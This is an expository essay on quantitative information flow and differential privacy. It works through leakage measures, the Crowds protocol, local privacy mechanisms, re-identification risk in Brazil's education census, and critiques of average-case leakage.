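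Randomized response, a method for surveys with embarrassing questions, is a simple test of the bound. In the version that Américo and colleagues describe, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly on heads, and on tails answers according to a second toss. The reported answer is then true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The entries in each column are 3/4 and 1/4, so their ratio, e^ε, is 3 and ε is about 1.10. With v = 2 and u = 1, the bound is 2 × 3/(1 + 3) = 1.5. The adversary's chance of guessing the true answer rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 1.5, which equals the bound.

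A privacy guarantee for each individual can coexist with a large total leak about the database. For 100 respondents, the bound on the leak is 58.5 bits out of a possible 100, but the adversary's chance of guessing everyone's answer correctly is only (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

McIver and Morgan's *Proving that Programs are Differentially Private* expresses the privacy condition as a bet. After seeing an output, the adversary can decline to bet or name two values of the secret, x and x′. If she bets, she wins 1 if the secret is x, loses e^ε if it is x′, and breaks even otherwise. A channel satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly when, starting from a uniform prior, no output makes a bet profitable.

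If she sees a "yes" in the survey and bets on it against "no", her expected profit with e^ε = 2 is 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, so the survey does not satisfy differential privacy with ε = ln 2. With e^ε = 3 her expected profit is 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, so the survey satisfies it with ε = ln 3. McIver and Morgan deduce that refining a differentially private channel preserves its guarantee, since refinement cannot make an unprofitable bet profitable.

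### Rare disclosures and worst cases

Low leakage does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a system reveals a secret bit 1% of the time and otherwise prints a fixed message:

| | "0" | "1" | Fixed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Secret 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The capacity is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.01, so an adversary gains almost nothing on average. But no finite ε satisfies the ratio condition, because 0.01 is greater than any multiple of zero. Differential privacy has to hold for every output, including the one that exposes someone completely, whereas capacity averages over outputs.

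Practitioners often use a weaker version that tolerates such cases. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version adds a small constant δ to the allowed probability of any set of outputs. The system above satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A system that publishes one random record out of n in full also satisfies it, with δ = 1/n, so people usually choose a δ far below 1/n.

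In 2019 Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi developed forms of refinement that compare channels by their worst outputs. Under this worst-case refinement, one channel is at least as safe as another if each of its posteriors is a weighted average of the other's posteriors, regardless of how often each posterior occurs. The 1% system is therefore no safer than one that always reveals the bit, since both can leave the adversary certain of either value. Ordinary refinement implies worst-case refinement, but the reverse fails. These two systems refine each other in the worst-case order, but in the ordinary order the system that always reveals the bit does not refine the 1% system.

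In *Explaining ǫ in local differential privacy through the lens of quantitative information*, Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2022) interpret ε in terms of information leakage. They study local differential privacy, where each person adds noise before handing over any data and the ratio condition applies to every pair of rows. They prove that e^ε is the largest factor by which any single output can increase an adversary's gain, over all priors and all non-negative gain functions, so ordinary capacity can never exceed e^ε.

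A mechanism with a smaller ε can still leak more to a particular adversary. Fernandes and colleagues compare two ways of answering a question with "yes", "maybe" or "no":

| True answer | G: yes | G: maybe | G: no | R: yes | R: maybe | R: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Maybe | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| No | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

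The largest ratio within a column is 4 for G and 3 for R, so R has the better ε. But with a uniform prior, R multiplies the chance of guessing correctly in one try by 1.80, and G multiplies it by 1.67. G's ratio of 4 matters to someone who is almost sure that the true answer is "no", because if G reports "yes", the probability she assigns to "yes" nearly quadruples.

### What *Beyond Epsilon* finds

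Companies use local differential privacy to find out how common different values are among their users, for example in telemetry from browsers and operating systems. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives channels for seven mechanisms used for this purpose. Engineers normally fix ε and choose the mechanism that gives the most accurate statistics. The paper compares how much information each one leaks at the same ε.

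The simplest mechanism generalizes randomized response to k values. It reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise reports a random other value. Unary encoding writes the value as k bits with a single 1 and randomizes each bit. The symmetric version flips zeros and ones with the same probability, while the optimized version uses different probabilities to make the statistics more accurate. Thresholding adds noise to each bit and reports whether the result exceeds a threshold θ between 1/2 and 1. Local hashing uses a random function to sort the k values into a few buckets and applies randomized response to the bucket.

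The capacity formulas of Gonze and colleagues give these results for 50 possible values and ε = 2. The last column shows the chance of guessing a user's value in one try after seeing the report, compared with 2% before it.

| Mechanism | Capacity | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized randomized response | 6.55 | 13.1% |
| Optimized unary encoding | 4.19 | 8.4% |
| Optimized local hashing | 4.10 | 8.2% |
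| Symmetric unary encoding | 2.72 | 5.4% |
| Thresholding, θ = 3/4 | 2.59 | 5.2% |
| Binary local hashing (two buckets) | 1.76 | 3.5% |

Generalized randomized response reaches the 2011 bound, so its leakage to an adversary who gets one guess is the highest possible for its ε. Binary local hashing with the same ε leaks just over a quarter as much.

The refinement results are stronger because they cover every adversary. For generalized randomized response, both kinds of unary encoding and thresholding, lowering ε always produces a refinement. This makes ε reliable for comparing leakage within any one of these mechanisms, but it is less reliable for comparing different mechanisms. Thresholding refines symmetric unary encoding at every ε and θ, but it refines the optimized version only if θ is high enough (at least about 0.90 when ε = 2). Neither unary encoding refines the other bit by bit,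 and Gonze and colleagues leave open whether one complete mechanism refines the other.

The comparison shows that ranking mechanisms by accuracy at the same ε can be unfair, since some may be more accurate simply because they leak more. It does not show that thresholding is the better choice. Refinement does not distinguish between an adversary and an analyst who wants accurate statistics, so a refinement that gives every adversary less information also gives the analyst less.

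The channel for local hashing also exposed a mistake in an earlier formula for how often an attacker correctly guesses a user's value. The derivation used the average number of values in a bucket where it should have used the average of one divided by that number. With two values, two buckets and e^ε = 3, the old formula gives a success rate of 75%. But half the time the random function puts both values in the same bucket, so the report reveals nothing and the attacker's success rate is 50%. The correct overall rate is the average of 50% and 75%, or 62.5%.

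### Timing, judges and votes

The remaining case studies add complications that Crowds and databases do not have. Chapters 19 and 20 examine how leakage accumulates when an adversary times many decryptions to find a key. One defence combines blinding, which randomizes each input, with bucketing, which delays every answer to one of a few fixed times. With two buckets, 1,000 decryptions can produce 2^1000 sequences of fast and slow answers. Blinding makes their order irrelevant, so only the number of slow answers matters. That number has 1,001 possible values, which limits the capacity to at most about 10 bits. Chapter 20 returns to the same attacks without treating decryption as a black box. Chapter 21 covers joint computation, using the example of three judges who want a majority verdict without disclosing their votes. Some leakage is inevitable, since a judge who votes to convict and sees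 an acquittal knows that both colleagues voted to acquit. A protocol should therefore reveal no more than the verdict does, and refinement can express this requirement. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2010) proved that refinement survives when a program becomes part of a larger one written in the paper's small programming language, so a designer can develop such a protocol in steps. Chapter 22 covers voting, where some leakage is intended because an election has to publish a result. With three voters and two equally popular candidates, the tally raises the chance of guessing a given person's vote from 1/2 to 3/4. This is the same as for randomized response, except that a unanimous tally reveals every vote with certainty.

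### Prior, observations and gains

The Crowds figures depend as much on the prior as on the gain function, which decided whether forwarding seemed useless or valuable. Suppose the adversary thinks one honest member is the initiator with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each. Forwarding then helps even against a single guess. Her chance of naming the initiator rises from 1/2 to 5/8 without forwarding and to 3/5 with p_f = 1/2, but stays at 1/2 with p_f = 1.

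Probable innocence fails under the same prior. With p_f = 1, if the member the adversary already suspected is detected, the probability that this member is the initiator rises to 2/3, which makes an accusation worthwhile again. Reiter and Rubin said explicitly that their guarantees assume no prior knowledge of the senders' behaviour.

A similar problem affects differential privacy when people's data are correlated. Suppose three relatives either all have a genetic trait or all lack it, and each answers a survey about it by randomized response. Each answer separately satisfies ε = ln 3, but an adversary who guesses from the majority answer is right 84% of the time, compared with 75% from a single answer.

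The adversary may also observe more than the table includes. The PRISM model checker's page about Crowds states the guarantee of probable innocence for "any single path". If an adversary can link two independent paths to the same user, even with p_f = 1 and a uniform prior, both paths lead to the same person 3/8 of the time, and that person is the initiator with probability 2/3. Crowds reduces this risk by reusing one path for a user's later requests. Someone who monitors all traffic to and from the user's computer can still see that she originated a request, but in a large crowd will probably not learn which website it is for. Reiter and Rubin also warned that a Java applet on a web page could bypass the crowd by connecting directly to the website.

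## How the book has been received, used and disputed

Springer's description of the book mentions two prizes for work by Alvim and his co-authors: the US National Security Agency's Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Award in 2015, and the 2020 Test of Time Award from ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software. Both honour papers that predate the book, since the first was awarded five years before it came out and test-of-time awards go to work that has already been influential for years.

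The reception of the book itself is less well documented. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, classes the book by Alvim and colleagues as an introductory exposition and has no review of it. The portal lists 11 works that cite the book, but one appeared in 2011, nine years before the book, so the count is unreliable. Alvim's website lists a course on quantitative information flow for the second half of 2022 but does not name a textbook.

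Much of the work that builds on the theory comes from the book's authors and their collaborators. Gibbons, McIver and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Information Flow with Monads in Haskell*, implemented hypers as a program that readers can run. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, list applications of QIF to machine learning, robotics, recommendation systems and fairness. The two outside groups discussed below, one of statisticians and one of information theorists, compare the theory with their own measures.

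### Brazil's education census

The authors' largest application is to real data from INEP, a Brazilian government agency that publishes a record for nearly every student in the country, from elementary school to graduate school. Each year's release covers about 50 million people, a quarter of the population, with about 90 attributes for each. *Brazil Data Commons* (2025), a paper about a platform for the country's public data, cites a finding that Brazil publishes educational data in much more detail than the United States, Australia or the Netherlands.

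A 2011 transparency law requires such publication by default, but a privacy law that took effect in 2021 restricts the release of data about individuals. INEP had removed direct identifiers and asked a team that included three of the book's authors what risks remained. *Flexible and scalable privacy assessment for very large datasets* (Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) describes the analysis.

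They classify attacks by three choices. The adversary may want to know whether someone is in the data, which record is theirs, or the value of a sensitive attribute about them. She may target one person or as many people as possible, and she may use one year's data or link several years. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of attack, and changing the gain function is enough to switch between many of them.

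A four-person dataset from the paper shows how the calculation works:

| Record | Language | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Male | Over 30 |
| 2 | Portuguese | Male | 30 or under |
| 3 | German | Female | 30 or under |
| 4 | German | Male | 30 or under |

The data are already public, so the adversary's prior comes from the table itself. The leak is whatever she learns about her target from elsewhere, such as gender and age. Without that information, she picks the right record with probability 1/4. With it, she can identify records 1 and 3 with certainty but has to guess between 2 and 4, so her average chance of success is 3/4. If she only wants to know the target's language, her chance rises from 1/2 (by guessing German) to 3/4.

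If the known attributes divide n records into k distinguishable groups, the chance of picking the right record rises from 1/n to k/n. The analysis therefore only requires counting groups, which is feasible even for 50 million records. ARX, a popular anonymization tool, could handle only about 23 million records with this many attributes, less than one year of the census.

The value of k depends on how many students actually share a birth date, a town and a school, so nobody could obtain it from the design of the release alone. Measurement adds this information to what can be calculated from a known channel. In a 2021 talk listed on the *Quantitative Information Flow* page of Topete, Alvim's research group, McIver reported that the ministry's proposed defences had serious vulnerabilities, and that in some cases fairly modest attacks led to "complete re-identification".

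Alvim and colleagues also wanted officials to understand the results. Officials can act more easily on a concrete warning than on a statement about conditional entropy. The researchers give the example of warning that an attacker could, with 80% probability, identify someone's children and find out where they go to school.

Publishing only totals would not remove the risk. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) treats published Brazilian trade figures as constraints on the underlying transactions, and often only one set of transactions fits all the figures. The paper adds that re-identification would still be possible, though perhaps less likely, if schools released only the number of students with disabilities. A follow-up project, Topete's *A QIF-Based Robust and Explainable Framework for Assessing Privacy Risks*, aims to test defences such as sampling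 and differential privacy on the census.

### Estimating leakage from samples

The census team knew its channel exactly, but many systems have unknown channels because the program is too complicated or its owner keeps the code secret. An analyst can still run the system many times with known secrets and record the outputs. Filling in the channel's table with the observed frequencies fails when there are many possible outputs. Suppose a system ignores its secret and prints a random number between one and a million. After 1,000 runs, nearly every number printed will have appeared only once, and so with only one secret. In a table built from these frequencies, nearly every output would appear to reveal the secret, although none does.

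In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) use machine learning instead. A program that learns to predict the secret from the output is carrying out the adversary's attack, so its error rate on new runs estimates the adversary's error rate. They focus on nearest-neighbour rules, which predict the secret that produced the most similar outputs. These rules need far fewer runs when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, and some can handle continuous outputs such as running times.

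In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues extended the approach from an adversary with one guess to other gain functions. They altered the training data so that the most frequent answer is also the one with the highest expected gain. In the cancer test discussed earlier, one adversary gained 1 for identifying an ill person and 1/124 for identifying a healthy one. An analyst can model her by duplicating each ill person's record so that it appears 124 times, while leaving each healthy person's record as it is. A standard learning algorithm trained on the enlarged dataset will search for the action with the highest expected gain. Romanelli and colleagues tested the method with nearest-neighbour rules and neural networks.

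Samples can expose a leak that the designer's table omits, if someone records the relevant signal. But they are better evidence that a system leaks than that it is safe. A learner may miss a pattern that a better one would find, so its success rate tends to understate the adversary's. Sampling can also miss rare events. If a system exposes its secret once in a million runs, a sample of 1,000 runs has only a 0.1% chance of including that leak.

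### The objection to averages

The standard measure of leakage averages over outputs, so it can make a rare exposure look unimportant even when the channel is complete and correct. Boreale (2013), in *An introduction to Quantitative Information Flow (QIF)*, gave an example with a billion people, only one of whom is at least 2.20 metres tall. The secret is a person's identity, and the system reveals whether that person reaches this height. A "yes" identifies the tall man with certainty. Yet with a uniform prior, the output only raises the adversary's average chance of naming the right person from one in a billion to two in a billion, a leak of 1 bit out of 30. Boreale, who works on QIF, warned that for privacy the measure "may not be adequate, because it is an average measure".

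The capacity theorem strengthens his point. Since the channel has only two outputs, a defender who uses the ratio will get a factor of at most 2 for any prior and any non-negative gain function.

Boreale and Paolini, in *Worst- and Average-Case Privacy Breaches in Randomization Mechanisms* (2012), compared the two perspectives formally. Their worst-case measure is the largest factor, up or down, by which any output can change the probability of any statement about the secret, under any prior. It equals the largest ratio between two entries in the same column. Their average-case measure is the one-guess leakage about a yes-or-no statement, and its greatest value in bits is

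log₂(1 + l/2),

where l is the largest total difference between two rows. For the system in the previous section that reveals a secret bit 1% of the time, l is 0.02 and the average-case measure is about 0.014 bits. The worst-case measure is infinite.

Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, use the objection to argue for a different framework. They describe a game between a Sender, who holds the data and chooses how to release information about them, and a Receiver, who updates a prior and takes the action that is worst for privacy. So far this resembles QIF. But QIF averages the result over both the outputs and the possible secrets, whereas Bon and colleagues examine each possible dataset x separately. If S(Q, x) is the Sender's privacy when the Receiver believes Q, and Q_T is the Receiver's belief after output T, they require that

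S(Q, x) − S(Q_T, x) ≤ κ with probability at least 1 − δ.

This must hold for every x and for every prior in a chosen class. The constant κ is the largest acceptable loss of privacy, and δ is a small allowed probability of failure.

If S is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Receiver assigns to the truth, the tall man in Boreale's example loses 30 bits of privacy every time the system runs on him, and everybody else loses almost nothing. The system therefore fails the test for any κ below 30 bits, no matter how few people are tall.

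The 1% system, however, passes with κ = 0 and δ = 0.01, because for each value of the secret it reveals nothing 99% of the time. The framework of Bon and colleagues therefore protects unusual people but still allows exposures that are equally rare for everyone. Bon and colleagues also acknowledge that considering many priors and many loss functions can make QIF more robust.

### Worst cases and prices

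QIF has a worst-case version of its own, which Soares and colleagues cite from the book. It replaces the average over outputs with the maximum:

V_g^max[π, C] = max_y V_g(π_y).

In Boreale's example, this measure raises the one-guess vulnerability from one in a billion to 1. But it also gives 1 for a login program with a random PIN, because a lucky guess confirms the PIN, so by this measure the program is no better than one that displays the PIN.

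In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) object that worst-case guarantees can reduce a system's performance too much. Their alternative measure averages over outputs but assumes the pair of secrets that is easiest to tell apart. It gives Boreale's system the worst possible rating, because the output always distinguishes the tall man from anyone else, and it rates the 1% system as nearly perfect. The login program also does badly, because trying one PIN always distinguishes that PIN from any other.

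A defender can also choose a gain function that gives rare exposures a large weight. Suppose the adversary earns a billion dollars for correctly naming the person, loses the same amount if she is wrong, and may stay silent. Before seeing the output, she stays silent and earns nothing. Afterwards, she speaks only if the answer is "yes", which happens one time in a billion, so her expected profit, and therefore the additive leakage, is one dollar per run. This leakage grows in proportion to the stakes. The limit of 2 does not apply because additive leakage is a difference and the gain function allows negative gains. But the defender has to assign a value to the exposure, and the result is still an average.

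### Leakage after one output

Another approach is to measure the leak after the system has run, using the output that actually occurred. A monitoring program could use this measure to decide whether to let the system continue. The traditional method subtracts the vulnerability before the output from the vulnerability after it, but Soares and colleagues show that this can give misleading answers.

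One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Bielova, has a secret that is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program prints a if the secret is 00 and b otherwise. After seeing b, the adversary knows that the first digit is 1, but the two remaining candidates are equally likely, whereas 00 was a strong favourite before. The secret's Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, so the traditional leakage is −0.33 bits, even though she has learned something true.

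Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using one distribution, the adversary's belief, both to determine what she does and to judge how well she does. Once b has appeared, her old belief that the secret was probably 00 is a bad standard for judging her. They therefore separate the two roles. The adversary chooses her action according to her belief, and the analyst calculates that action's expected gain using a *baseline*, the available distribution closest to the truth.

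If the baseline is the posterior after the output, the one-guess results are:

| Output | Probability | Traditional leakage | Leakage against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/8 | 1 − 7/8 = 1/8 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| b | 1/8 | 1/2 − 7/8 = −3/8 | 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/16 | 1/16 |

After b, her old guess of 00 is certainly wrong and her new guess is right half the time, so the leakage is 1/2. After a, she makes the same correct guess as before and gains nothing. The averages agree, so the problem does not appear when an analyst considers all outputs together. Soares and colleagues prove that their measure is consistent with the standard theory in this way, for both the average and the worst case.

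The traditional method can also mislead a defender who is comparing two systems. Suppose a health database answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the database reports "yes", an observer guesses "yes" and believes she has a 2/3 chance of being right. The engineers then add a second step that changes each reported "yes" to "no" half the time. An observer who sees "no" after this step guesses "no" and believes she has a 5/9 chance of being right. The lower chance makes the second step seem to help, but if the true answer is "no", the first observer is wrong and the second is right.

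The two figures are not comparable, because 2/3 assumes that the first step produced "yes", while 5/9 allows for both possibilities. Extra noise never helps an adversary on average, but it can help her in a particular run. Soares and colleagues accept that their measure can increase after such a step, or become negative, when the analysis considers several steps in sequence. The measure also requires a way to decide which of two states of knowledge is closer to the truth.

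For Boreale's tall man, the new measure gives a leakage of almost 1 after a "yes", so it reflects the exposure, but by then the adversary has seen the answer. A monitor that withheld only the "yes" answers would not help, since an observer who knew the rule could infer a "yes" whenever no answer came.

### Maximal leakage

Information theorists reached the book's capacity formula from a different direction. Their measure, *maximal leakage*, assumes that the prior on the secret X is known but that the adversary's interest is not. She may want to guess any function U of X, possibly a random one. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise her chance of guessing U, over all possible choices of U. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2023), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, credit Issa and colleagues with the definition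 and with the proof that it equals

log Σ_y max_x C(x, y),

where x ranges over secrets with nonzero probability. This is the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima.

The answers agree because dividing a likely secret into many labels has the same effect as reducing the reward for guessing it. In the cancer test, suppose 1 person in 125 is ill, and let U be "ill" for an ill person and one of 124 equally likely labels for a healthy one. Every value of U then has probability 1/125. After the test, the adversary guesses U correctly with probability (0.90 + 0.93)/125, which is 1.83 times the probability before it. The factor is the same for the adversary who earned only 1/124 for identifying a healthy person.

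Kurri and colleagues add gain functions to this approach, though of a narrower kind than the book's. Their adversary assigns probabilities to the possible values of U, and her gain is g(t), where t is the probability she gave to the true value. They prove that maximal leakage is an upper bound for every non-negative g, even with several guesses, and that a class of concave functions attains it. Other functions need different formulas, such as g(t) = 1 + t, which gives her a gain of 1 even when she gave the true value zero probability. The general problem in the book's setting, finding the worst prior for a given gain function, remains open. Kurri and colleagues avoid it by restricting g and taking the worst case over U.

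They also extend *pointwise maximal leakage*, which Saeidian and colleagues introduced to measure the leak from a single output y. It equals

log max_x p(x | y) / p(x),

and Kurri and colleagues show that the formula stays the same for a wide range of gain functions. In Boreale's example, a "yes" raises the tall man's probability from one in a billion to 1, so its pointwise leakage is 30 bits. A "no" leaks about a billionth of a bit. Averaged over both outputs in the usual way, the same system has a maximal leakage of 1 bit.
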